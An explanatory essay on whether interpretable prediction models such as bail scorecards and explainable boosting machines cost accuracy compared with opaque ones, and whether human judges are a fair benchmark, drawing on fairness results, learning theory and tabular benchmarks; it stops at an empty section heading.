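# Transparency and accuracy in algorithmic decisions, and whether human decision-making is a fair benchmark for opaque algorithms

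## The two questions and the terms they need

Courts, hospitals, banks and welfare offices use statistical models to predict what will happen to a person, and the prediction informs their decision. Some of these models are short enough to fit on a card, while others add up thousands of small rules, and nobody, including the people who built them, can follow how they reach a given prediction. Two long-running disputes concern such models. Statisticians and computer scientists disagree about whether a model must be hard to follow in order to predict well, as Leo Breiman suggested in 2001 when he wrote that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Psychologists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how a model should compare with the person who would otherwise decide. Paul Meehl made such a comparison, between clinicians and formulas, as early as 1954.

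Bail hearings raise both questions. In the United States, a judge sees most defendants shortly after arrest and must choose between releasing them on their own recognizance (a promise to return to court) and setting bail, which many cannot pay. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) examined 165,000 such cases involving nonviolent offenses in one large city. The judges released 69% of defendants on their own recognizance. Some judges released more than 90% this way and others about half, so a defendant's chance of release without bail depended considerably on which judge heard the case.

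Suppose the judge now has a risk score, a number that estimates how likely this defendant is to miss a hearing. The first question is whether a score the judge can read predicts worse than the best score nobody can read. The accuracy cost is the predictive performance a court gives up by choosing the best readable model over the best model of any kind. The second question is whether an unreadable score that does predict better is justified if it also predicts better than the judge. People who answer yes apply a human benchmark, which means they evaluate the machine against what human decision-makers achieve on the same task. They often add that the judge's reasoning is no easier to inspect than the model, and that demanding more transparency from the machine is a double standard.

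### A scorecard worked by hand

The most widely used bail score in the United States is the Public Safety Assessment. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) reports that hundreds of localities across at least 26 states have adopted it. The tool produces three scores, and the one for failure to appear in court uses only four factors. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organization that publishes the tool. The defendant is invented. Police arrest him for theft while an earlier charge is pending, and he has one old conviction and missed one hearing last year.

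| Line on the card | Points available | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending at arrest | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 0 for none, 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 2 |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 7 | 4 |

A second step converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6, on which 3 points and 4 points both become a 4. The man's lawyer can check every line against the court record and see how correcting an error would change the score. If the pending charge belongs to somebody else, the total drops to 3 but the scaled score stays at 4. If the missed hearing was a clerk's mistake, the total drops to 2 and the scaled score to 3, so the lawyer has more reason to contest the missed hearing. A judge who thinks the man's job or the seriousness of the theft matters can see from the card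 that this score includes neither.

Officials use a computer to add up the points, because Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids doing so by hand, to avoid human error. A readable score is valuable because people can check it and object to it, and people can still do both in court when a computer does the sum.

A model made of 500 boosted trees could replace the card. Boosted trees are a standard method for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns with meaningful fields such as age or number of arrests. Each tree is a small flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The algorithm builds the trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up all 500 numbers to get the prediction. A tree that asks four questions on the way down can hold 15 questions and 16 end numbers, so the whole model may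 hold 7,500 questions and 8,000 end numbers. A patient clerk could still compute the man's score by answering 2,000 of those questions, but could not say how much the missed hearing added to it. The missed hearing may appear in hundreds of trees, each time next to different questions, so it doesn't add a fixed number of points; its effect may depend on his age in one tree and on the pending charge in another.

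This mixing causes more of the trouble than the number of trees does. If each tree uses only one input, all the trees that use age add up to one curve that anybody can plot. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per input. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves come from boosted trees, usually with some extra terms for pairs of inputs.

### What counts as interpretable, and what as opaque

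An interpretable model is one whose own workings a person can read and follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that anyone can make the definition much tighter. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she asks that a model obey constraints that suit its field, such as using few inputs or never lowering the predicted risk as a particular input rises. In practice, researchers apply the term broadly. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues include small decision trees, which a person can work through mentally; explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which a person can read only part by part; and nearest-neighbor methods, which predict from the most similar past cases and are transparent only in their procedure. This breadth matters because the best model in a wide class is always at least as accurate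 as the best model in a narrower class inside it. A researcher who counts EBMs as interpretable may therefore find no loss of accuracy where one who accepts only models that fit on a card finds a large loss.

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes opacity caused by a company or state's deliberate secrecy, by onlookers' technical illiteracy, and by the nature and scale of machine learning. Publishing a model ends the secrecy and training people reduces the illiteracy, but neither makes it possible to follow a model that combines 500 decision trees. A model can also be secret without being complex. The maker of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, does not publish its formula, but Rudin reads the documentation as describing a model that people could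 follow if the company released it.

A simple, published model may still have no good reason behind its rules. The Burgess parole score of 1928, a precursor of today's scorecards, added points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone could read the score without learning why an immigrant should stay in prison longer. The same problem arises with more respectable inputs. Jung and colleagues built a bail rule that uses only age and past missed hearings. A defendant aged 18 to 20 gets 8 points for age, the same number that two missed hearings add, so a 19-year-old with no missed hearings scores the same as a 60-year-old with two. The rule's clarity doesn't settle whether that is fair, but it does let people see the choice and argue about it.

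### Explanations made afterwards

Makers of opaque models often offer a post-hoc explanation, in which a second method accounts for an output after the model has produced it. The explanation may list the inputs that moved the score most, or it may be a simple model that imitates the complex one. Either way, it only approximates how the model works. An interpretable model doesn't need a post-hoc explanation because its own explanation is, as Billa and colleagues put it, "an exact representation of the model's internal logic".

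A simple imitation of a model can work very differently from the model itself. In Rudin's example, age and criminal history correlate with race in American arrest data, so a simple imitation of a reoffending model could reproduce most of its predictions with the rule that black defendants will be rearrested, even if the model never used race. A defendant who heard that explanation would learn something false about how the model works. Even an imitation that matches the model's predictions for nine defendants in ten may do so for different reasons. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares methods that highlight important regions of an image to a real estate agent who attributes a price to the roof and the backyard without explaining how either entered the calculation.

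Rudin goes a little too far in concluding that post-hoc explanations must be wrong because a perfectly faithful one would simply be the model. An explanation such as "Had he attended last year's hearing, the model would have rated him low risk" is either exactly true or exactly false, and anyone with access to the model can test it by running the model again. But it covers little, so it doesn't help a judge decide how far to adjust the score for a fact about the defendant that the model never received.

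### Measuring how well a score predicts

Any claim about a loss of accuracy depends on how accuracy is measured. In the narrow sense, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, and it requires a cutoff above which a score counts as high risk. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed a hearing had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who attended, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score is calibrated if predicted risks match observed rates, both overall and within each group, so that about 20% of the people scored at 20% risk miss a hearing. The false positive rate is the share flagged as high risk among people who attended, and the false negative rate is the share not flagged among people who missed a hearing.

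The table works these out for two invented groups of 100 defendants each and a score with only two levels, flagged and not flagged.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, missed a hearing | 42 | 14 |
| Flagged, attended | 18 | 6 |
| Not flagged, missed a hearing | 8 | 16 |
| Not flagged, attended | 32 | 64 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 78% |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Share of flagged who missed a hearing | 70% | 70% |
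| Share of unflagged who missed a hearing | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 9% |
| False negative rate | 16% | 53% |

The share of flagged people who come back is the same in both groups, and so is the share of unflagged people who come back. Accuracy is higher in group B, but a rule that flagged nobody would be correct for 70% of that group, and the score's AUROC is lower there, meaning it is worse at separating people who come back from those who don't. The groups differ most in their errors. Of the people who would have come back anyway, the score flags more than a third in group A and fewer than a tenth in group B.

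No cleverer score with the same calibration would remove that difference. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation that forces it. Write p for the share of a group that fails, PPV for the share of flagged people who fail, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate unless prediction is perfect. The public dispute over COMPAS is an example. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. The score's defenders replied that a given score corresponded to much the same reoffending rate in both groups. Both sides' figures were correct, and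 in the Florida data 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The same constraint applies to judges' predictions, so the claim that an algorithm is better than a judge means little without a stated measure.

A readable score can also predict poorly. Zottola and colleagues checked the four-line card against the records of 4,570 cases in Pennington County, South Dakota, in which the court had released the defendant without bail. The AUROC was 0.55 overall, barely above guessing, with 0.64 for white defendants and 0.48 for Native Americans. Among people with the lowest risk score, 84% of white defendants attended their hearings, compared with 43% of Native Americans. The tool does not use race. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) points out that age is its only demographic factor. The county's records may partly explain the result, because staff logged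 only the first failure, so a person whom the police rearrested before any missed hearing counted as having attended. A dozen earlier validations elsewhere rated the same score fair or better. Finding the Pennington result required data on outcomes, because nobody could have found it by reading the card.

Outcome data are also incomplete, because a court can observe whether a defendant returns to court only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every attempt to compare a score with a judge on past cases.

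### How the questions connect

Jung and colleagues made both comparisons on the same defendants. They trained a random forest, which combined the predictions of 1,000 separately trained decision trees, on 64 facts about each case. It performed almost identically to their two-fact rule, and both did better than nearly all of the 23 judges with the heaviest caseloads. By their estimate, releasing everyone who scored below 10.5 on the simple rule would have freed 84% of defendants without bail instead of 69%, while the share who missed a hearing would have risen only from 13.3% to 13.6%. These figures are estimates because selective labels meant the researchers had to model the outcomes they couldn't observe. They assumed that judges acted on nothing relevant beyond the written record, though they report that their conclusions held when they tested this assumption.

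If the estimates are right, the forest's better performance than the judges doesn't justify using the forest, because the two-fact rule also outperforms them. When an interpretable model is just as accurate, there must be some other reason to use an opaque one. A company may want to protect its product, a court may fear that people will game a published formula, or a good interpretable model may take more work to build. Rudin finds such reasons weak when the stakes are high and suggests a legal rule against deploying a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

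The argument changes if the forest is more accurate than the card. Suppose that, at the same release rate, the forest prevented one more missed hearing per hundred releases. In a court that releases 10,000 people a year, that would mean 100 fewer missed hearings, and somebody would have to decide whether that justifies using a score no defendant can check. The judge's record does not help with that decision, because the court could use the card and still do better than the judge. The record does matter to whether the court should use a score at all. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* stresses that the tool does not replace judicial discretion, so the relevant comparison may be between a judge alone and a judge with a score.

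The human benchmark matters most where an opaque model beats the human expert and no interpretable model does. The usual example is a robotic surgeon that nobody understands but that outperforms the human one. Rudin and colleagues call the choice moot once somebody builds an interpretable robotic surgeon, and they expect that somebody can. This is a prediction about how much accuracy an interpretable model would give up, and a patient who needs the operation before one is built still has to choose between the opaque machine and the human surgeon.

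## What theory says about the accuracy cost of interpretable models

Leo Breiman, who invented the random forest and helped create the decision tree method CART, published *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* in 2001. The paper divides statisticians into those who write down an equation for how nature produced the data and those who train whatever algorithm predicts best. Breiman favored the second approach, but he thought it generally sacrificed interpretability, a problem he called the Occam dilemma: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. DARPA, the US defense research agency, later illustrated a funding announcement with a chart of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin points out that the chart isn't based on data and its axes have no units.

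Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman considered too few kinds of simple model, only linear equations and CART trees. In a linear model of reoffending, each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount, but the real risk falls with age and then levels off, a shape that a GAM can follow. CART chooses its questions by rules of thumb and never checks whether another tree of the same size would do better, so its grade of B does not apply to trees in general. Computers in 1984 could not search properly for the best small tree, but the search now takes seconds or minutes.

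Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac, told Breiman much the same at the time. He reported in a published comment that his models did equally well on test data with anything from 27 to 36 inputs. One of his large scorecards slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that Hoadley's algorithm was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. One lender's data isn't enough to tell which of them is right, but learning theory shows what would have to be true for either to be right.

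### What a restriction costs and what it saves

The argument for a cost is simply that narrowing a class of models can't improve its best member. Let H be all the models that a learning method could produce, H_I those among them that people can read, and R(h) the risk of a model h, meaning the share of new cases it gets wrong. Then

min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I.

This holds whatever "readable" means. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) treat interpretability as a constraint on learning, without defining it. They analyze how any such constraint affects the risk, provided that nobody uses the training data to decide which models count as readable.

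The inequality compares the best model in each class, and an analyst never has the best model. She has a finite file of past cases and picks the model that fits them best. Its error has three parts:

- **Noise** is the error that even a perfect model would make, because people with identical inputs have different outcomes.
- **Approximation error** is what the best model in the class adds to the noise.
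- **Estimation error** is what the analyst adds by picking a model that fits the accidents of her file instead of the best model in the class.

Restricting the model class either raises the approximation error or leaves it unchanged. It usually lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data.

In this invented example, a court wants to predict missed hearings and can choose between a scorecard and a forest of decision trees. Estimation error here shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows, the usual worst-case rate, so a hundred times as many rows cut it to a tenth. The figures are percentages of cases the model gets wrong.

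| | Scorecard, 1,000 rows | Forest, 1,000 rows | Scorecard, 100,000 rows | Forest, 100,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Approximation error | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Estimation error | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total | 23 | 26.5 | 22.1 | 21.1 |

The scorecard is 3.5 points better than the forest with 1,000 rows, about equal with 11,000, and 1 point worse with 100,000. However much data the court collects, the forest's lead never exceeds 1.5 points, the difference in approximation error.

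Dziugaite and colleagues work out the general conditions under which restricting a class of models to interpretable ones reduces accuracy. They measure the capacity of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its models could label in every possible way. When the number of training cases far exceeds the capacity of the full class, estimation error is negligible, and the restriction reduces accuracy only by the difference in approximation error, which may be zero. With less data, the restriction may leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. So some researchers can report that interpretable models are less accurate, and others that they are more accurate, without contradicting each other.

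However, if the full class contains a nearly perfect model and the readable class doesn't, estimation error in the full class can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of rows rather than to its square root. The forest would then match the readable model's accuracy with far fewer rows. This requires a problem with very little noise.

### Why many good models may include a simple one

None of this establishes how large the difference in approximation error is on real problems. Rudin and her coauthors argue that it is often close to zero, starting from another idea in Breiman's essay. Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. He used it to criticize statisticians who inferred nature's mechanism from one preferred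 equation, while Rudin uses it to argue against his Occam dilemma.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class F as

Rset(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}.

Here L is the average loss on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is a margin the analyst chooses. If the best model misclassifies 20% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of F that lies in the set. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), an accuracy cost arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

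The argument that a large set does contain a simple model runs as follows:

1. Take a complex class, such as deep trees, and a simple class inside it, such as shallow trees.
2. Assume that the simple class covers the complex one, so that every accurate complex model has a simple model within some distance δ. Distance here measures how much two models' predictions differ.
3. Assume that the loss is smooth, so that two models at distance δ differ in loss by at most a constant K times δ.
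4. Fit as many balls of radius δ as possible into the Rashomon set without overlap. The model at the center of each ball has a simple neighbor within δ. That neighbor lies inside the ball, so it is accurate too.

The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls that fit inside it. Because these models come from a low-capacity class, standard learning theory limits the gap between their training and test error.

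Much of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. If every accurate complex model has a simple neighbor within δ, so does the best one, and that neighbor's loss is at most Kδ higher. When Kδ is below the margin θ, a good simple model exists however small the Rashomon set is. The size of the set matters when the simple models are too far apart for that guarantee. Suppose a small tree disagrees with the best forest on 300 of 10,000 defendants. The tree's error could be as much as 3 points higher, but if those 300 cases are close to coin tosses, the forest may be right on 165 of them and the tree on 135, a gap of only 0.3 points. In a large Rashomon set, models can differ a lot with little difference in accuracy, so even a fairly distant simple model may be a good one.

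Semenova and colleagues quantify this with an artificial case in which the simple class is a random draw from 100,000 complex models. If 1% of the complex models are accurate, a draw of 526 models has a more than 99% chance of including an accurate one. If only 0.1% are accurate, the same assurance requires a draw of 5,156. They acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class at random. Interpretable models might all fall in a part of the larger class where no model predicts well. They also concede that an analyst can rarely verify most of their conditions on real data.

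*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) shows how the covering assumption can fail. It examines whether decision trees built from a given set of simple questions can approximate a fixed target, however the cases are distributed. Suppose the target is "yes" inside a circle and "no" outside it. If every question is about horizontal position, then for some distributions no tree comes close. If questions can be about which side of any straight line a case falls on, a tree can match the target as closely as desired for any distribution, but no single limit on depth works for all distributions, because cases can crowd ever closer to the circle's edge. If no case falls in a narrow band around the edge, one fixed depth is enough for any accuracy and any distribution.

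They prove that every target falls into one of these three situations. If any general limit on depth exists, a constant limit also exists. This is encouraging for small trees, though the constant could still be far too large for a tree to fit on a card.

### Where noise comes in

The argument matters only if real datasets have large Rashomon sets. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that noise produces them. If a model is wrong about 10% of cases and 20% of the recorded outcomes are flipped at random, the model disagrees with 26% of the records, and the variance of its loss rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Higher variance makes training error a poorer guide to test error. An analyst who checks her models on held-out cases notices the growing gap between the two and moves to a simpler class of models. In that class, a larger fraction of the models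 come close to the best one in accuracy, because each extra level of a decision tree adds bad trees faster than good ones.

They prove the last step for decision trees, under assumptions about the inputs and the leaves. Across 19 datasets, they also found that the Rashomon ratio fell as the models became more complex. When they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees in a class of fixed size rose on average. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, they prove that noise in the inputs raises the ratio. Otherwise, they say, the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

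Their four steps explain well why careful analysts end up with simple models on noisy data. But analysts simplify to reduce estimation error, which disappears with enough rows. In the court's example, more noise would push the break-even point above 11,000 rows but wouldn't remove it. Also, models in the last step count as good relative to the best simple model, so a high ratio there doesn't show that the best simple model matches the best complex one.

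Noise also shrinks the measured accuracy gap between models, however much data there is. If a share ρ of outcomes flips at random, the gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With 20% flips, a gap of 1.5 points becomes 0.9, so more models fall within a fixed margin of the best. Which gap matters depends on where the noise comes from. If it comes from the unpredictability of defendants' lives, the court loses only 0.9 points of accuracy by using the simple model. If it comes from clerks recording outcomes wrongly, the simple model's true error rate is still 1.5 points higher, although the measured gap is only 0.9.

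Rudin concludes that some prediction problems are noisy and others are not. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is not noisy because the image determines the label, whereas a released prisoner may or may not commit another crime depending on jobs, friends and luck that no file records. She writes that complex neural networks dominate image and language problems but have made no headway on many noisy ones "because they can't." She came to this view through work she began in 2007 on predicting manhole fires in New York from repair tickets and electrical records that went back to the 1880s. No complex method improved on logistic regression, and a readable model let the power company's engineers spot errors in the data.

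Rudin's own group describes some exceptions to this division. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that a standard collection of handwritten digits contains little noise, yet almost every method classifies it accurately because the classes are far apart. They also describe a case where the Rashomon set is tiny, which occurs when a complicated function produces the labels without any noise. An existing complicated model is such a function, so imitating it with a simpler model tends to lose accuracy, even where a simple model trained directly on the outcomes would not. This is another difficulty for post-hoc explanations.

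Noise also depends on the model's inputs. Imagine 100 defendants who look identical on a court's scorecard, 30 of whom will miss a hearing. No model that uses only the card's inputs can make fewer than 30 mistakes. Then the court starts sending text reminders and records who replies. All 50 who reply come to court, and 30 of the 50 who don't reply stay away. Flagging everyone who didn't reply leaves 20 mistakes, so a third of the apparent noise came from missing information. The court could add a line to the card for whether the defendant replied. If the useful information were in the wording of the replies, though, it would be hard to capture on a card, but a language model might be able to use it.

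For this reason, Rudin and colleagues claim too much when they write that one can tell from the presence of noise alone, before seeing any data, whether simple and accurate models will exist. Noise makes it more likely that an interpretable model will lose little accuracy for a given set of inputs. Only comparisons on real data can establish whether the loss is small on typical tables, and richer inputs may change the answer.

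### Finding the simple model and reading it

A proof that an accurate simple model exists doesn't necessarily provide a practical way to find it. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with rules made of three alternatives, such as "flag the defendant if he has a pending charge and a missed hearing, or is under 21 and has a conviction, or has no phone, no job and no fixed address." Anybody can read such a rule, but even when a perfect one exists, no algorithm can reliably find it in a time that grows only moderately with the number of facts, unless RP and NP are the same. Most theorists believe that these two classes of computational problem are different.

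An algorithm can quickly find an equivalent rule if the rule can take a longer form, as a list of conditions that must all hold. Each condition combines one fact from each alternative, such as "a pending charge, or under 21, or no phone", and the rule above expands into 12 of them. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are 64,000 possible conditions, and the algorithm can remove those that the data contradict. Given enough data, the resulting list predicts as well as the readable rule, but it may be far too long to read. The readable class has zero approximation error here, so the whole loss from requiring a readable rule comes from the search for one.

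Worst cases like this don't rule out success on ordinary datasets. Rudin describes CORELS, a program that looks for the list of if-then rules with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty per rule. With a penalty of 0.01, each added rule must reduce training error by at least one percentage point. CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida reoffending data in under a minute. Newer programs find every good small tree for a dataset, usually within minutes, so that a user can choose among them. According to Rudin and colleagues, CART rarely finds one of these trees, even after many runs on different parts of the data. That supports Rudin's complaint about Breiman's evidence.

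A simple model, once found, may still be hard for people to understand. In these proofs, "simple" means that a class of models has few members or low capacity. A polynomial of degree ten is simpler in this sense than one of degree twenty, but neither would help a judge. *Disciplining Deliberation* observes that people also rarely want interpretability for its own sake. A lawyer wants to contest a score, and a doctor wants to notice when the model is wrong. Theorems about Rashomon sets don't show that a small decision tree lets them do these things.

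### When simplifying costs equity as well

Apart from any increase in total error, simplifying a scoring rule can harm a disadvantaged group, as *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves. In its model, an organization ranks applicants from an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D. Each applicant's true value depends on their features, not their group, but the ratio of A to D applicants rises with true value. A simple rule, such as a short decision tree, sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, then scores everyone at their cell's average true value. Efficiency is the average true value of the applicants admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from D. The paper proves that for every simple rule, some other rule does at least as well on both measures at every admission rate and better on both at some rate.

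This version of their example uses invented numbers. An employer has 100 jobs and 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group D. Only applicants who would pass two tests can do the work. In group A, 90% would pass the first test and, independently, 80% would pass the second, so 360 of the 500 can do the work. In group D, the rates are 10% and 20%, so 10 of the 500 can. An employer who uses only the first test hires at random from the 450 people in A and 50 in D who pass it. The table gives expected numbers among the 100 hired.

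| Ranking rule | Able to do the work | From group D |
|---|---|---|
| First test only | 74 | 10 |
| First test, but D applicants who pass both tests come first | 76 | 17 |
| First test, then A ahead of D | 80 | 0 |
| Both tests, ignoring group | 100 | 3 |

Giving the ten able D applicants a cell of their own improves both figures, as the theorem implies. The third row illustrates how dropping the second test makes group membership informative. Among people who passed the first test, 80% of those from A can do the work, but only 20% of those from D. An employer who cares only about output therefore gains a reason to discriminate that didn't exist before. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks widened after such laws took effect.

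The theorem does not guarantee that any particular complex model will improve both figures. In the last row, using both tests and ignoring group gives the employer 100 able workers but fewer people from D than the first test alone. The rule that improves both figures treats the two groups differently, which the law may forbid. The theorem also assumes that each applicant's true value is known, so it leaves out estimation error, where simple models have their main advantage. And it applies only to rules that lump people of different value together. It covers a short scorecard that ignores group, if each score stands for the average outcome of the people who receive it, but not a GAM that gives almost everyone a different score.

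Rudin and colleagues treat the theorem as a result about simplifying a fixed function, which they distinguish from learning from noisy outcomes. This distinction only partly limits where the theorem applies, because an applicant's true value can itself be a probability, such as the chance of staying in the job for a year. The theorem then holds however noisy the individual outcomes are, though noise makes those probabilities harder to learn, so the number of rows matters again. The theorem also applies to human judgment. Kleinberg and Mullainathan apply it to stereotypes, and a judge who mentally sorts defendants into a few types is using a simple rule in their sense.

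## Accuracy comparisons on tabular data

Theory doesn't settle how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, so researchers measure it by running interpretable and opaque models on the same tables. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) found that an explainable boosting machine (EBM) came within 0.001 AUROC of the best of ten models. In a leaderboard of 51 datasets reproduced in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the best EBM entry ranks 58th of 99. These results are compatible because they come from different kinds of data and use different measures, a difference in score in the first and a rank in the second.

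### Running a fair comparison

An analyst can make almost any model look the most accurate by setting up the others carelessly. Every learning method has settings, such as the number of trees in a random forest, and good settings can matter more than the choice of method. A fair comparison puts similar effort into finding good settings for each method. It scores the models on held-out cases, which are cases not used to train the models or choose their settings, because a model that had memorized its training cases would otherwise look perfect. It also uses many datasets, since a single dataset may happen to suit one method.

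Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public leaderboard along these lines. They ran each tunable method with its default settings and with 200 random alternatives, and for the EBM they took the range of alternatives from its developers. To choose among the settings, they divided the training cases into eight parts, trained on seven and scored the eighth, repeating this until each part had been scored. They scored the chosen model on the held-out cases only after choosing the settings. On small datasets they repeated the whole procedure for 30 different splits. The first round involved training about 25 million models.

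They examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. The rejected datasets included duplicates, tables derived from images, tables generated by a formula, and tables whose preparation had leaked the outcome into the inputs. They also required each dataset to have between 500 and 250,000 training rows and to raise no obvious ethical concerns. The ethical rule makes sense for a public leaderboard, but it may exclude some of the decisions about people for which interpretability matters most.

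### How a GAM and an EBM reach a prediction

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, a GAM with m inputs computes

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_m(x_m).

The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when p is 50% and negative when p is lower. On the right, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that gives the number of points for one input. A GA2M also has pair terms, written f_ij(x_i, x_j). Each depends on two inputs, and an analyst can plot it as a colored map.

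The example is again the man whom police arrested for theft while an earlier charge was pending, here assumed to be 24. The points in this table and the model, which has three curves and one pair term, are invented.

| Term | With last year's missed hearing | If the missed hearing was a clerk's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | +0.8 | −0.3 |
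| Age | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Pending charge | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Age and pending charge together | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total log-odds | −0.8 | −1.9 |
| Predicted chance of missing a hearing | 31% | 13% |

As with the scorecard, the man's lawyer can see what each fact contributes. But here the points come from curves with many possible values, so the lawyer needs the plots or a computer to find them.

An EBM is a model of this kind whose curves come from boosted trees that use one input each. The training algorithm fits a very small tree to the current errors using age alone and adds a fraction of its correction to the model. It then does the same with missed hearings and each of the other inputs, and repeats the cycle for thousands of rounds. At the end, the age trees add up to a single curve, which can be stored in a lookup table. The algorithm then looks for pairs of inputs that could reduce the remaining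 error and fits two-input trees to the most promising pairs.

Older GAMs usually build their curves from splines, smooth pieces of polynomial joined end to end. An EBM's curves go up and down in steps. The steps can capture a sudden jump, such as a change in care at age 65, but they can also fit noise in the training data.

### Studies that find little or no cost

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other common models on 20 datasets. After an extensive search for good settings, totalling 68,500 runs, they concluded that tabular data show "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. According to Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, five of the seven other models were opaque: a random forest, two boosted-tree programs and two neural networks.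 The other two were a linear model and a decision tree.

The word "strict" narrows that conclusion considerably. The study is evidence against the idea that interpretable models are always less accurate, but it is compatible with an average accuracy loss of a percent or two. The study also predates the tabular foundation models that now lead the benchmarks.

The heart-attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues gives a more precise figure for a single problem. They used a 2022 national telephone survey in which 5.7% of 442,067 American adults reported a past heart attack diagnosis. The models used up to 39 other survey answers to identify these people. The researchers tuned each model on one fifth of the data and tested it on another fifth, and did this for five different splits. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the ten models. XGBoost and CatBoost are boosted-tree programs, and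 TabICL is a tabular foundation model.

| Model | All 39 answers | Without two giveaway answers | Only 15 answers that need no clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8223 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

The two giveaway answers concerned an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Both often follow a heart attack, so they help a model recognize heart attacks that doctors already know about but are little use for screening. Dropping them lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, more than ten times the 0.0045 gap between the best and worst of the ten models. For a hospital, deciding whether to include these two answers therefore matters more than choosing between an EBM and a neural network.

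Without the giveaway features, the EBM's AUC was 0.0010 lower than TabICL's. Out of 1,000 random pairs of people, one with a past heart attack and one without, TabICL would put one more pair in the right order than the EBM. TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second.

This problem favored interpretable models, though. Logistic regression, which has no curves or pair terms unless an analyst adds them, was only 0.0035 behind the leader, so the survey answers evidently contain little that a complex model could exploit. The strongest opaque competitor, the original TabICL, was also not very strong by the standards of late 2026. On the classification datasets in Cheng and colleagues' leaderboard, it rates about the same as tuned boosted trees and far below the newest foundation models.

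### The evidence for a cost

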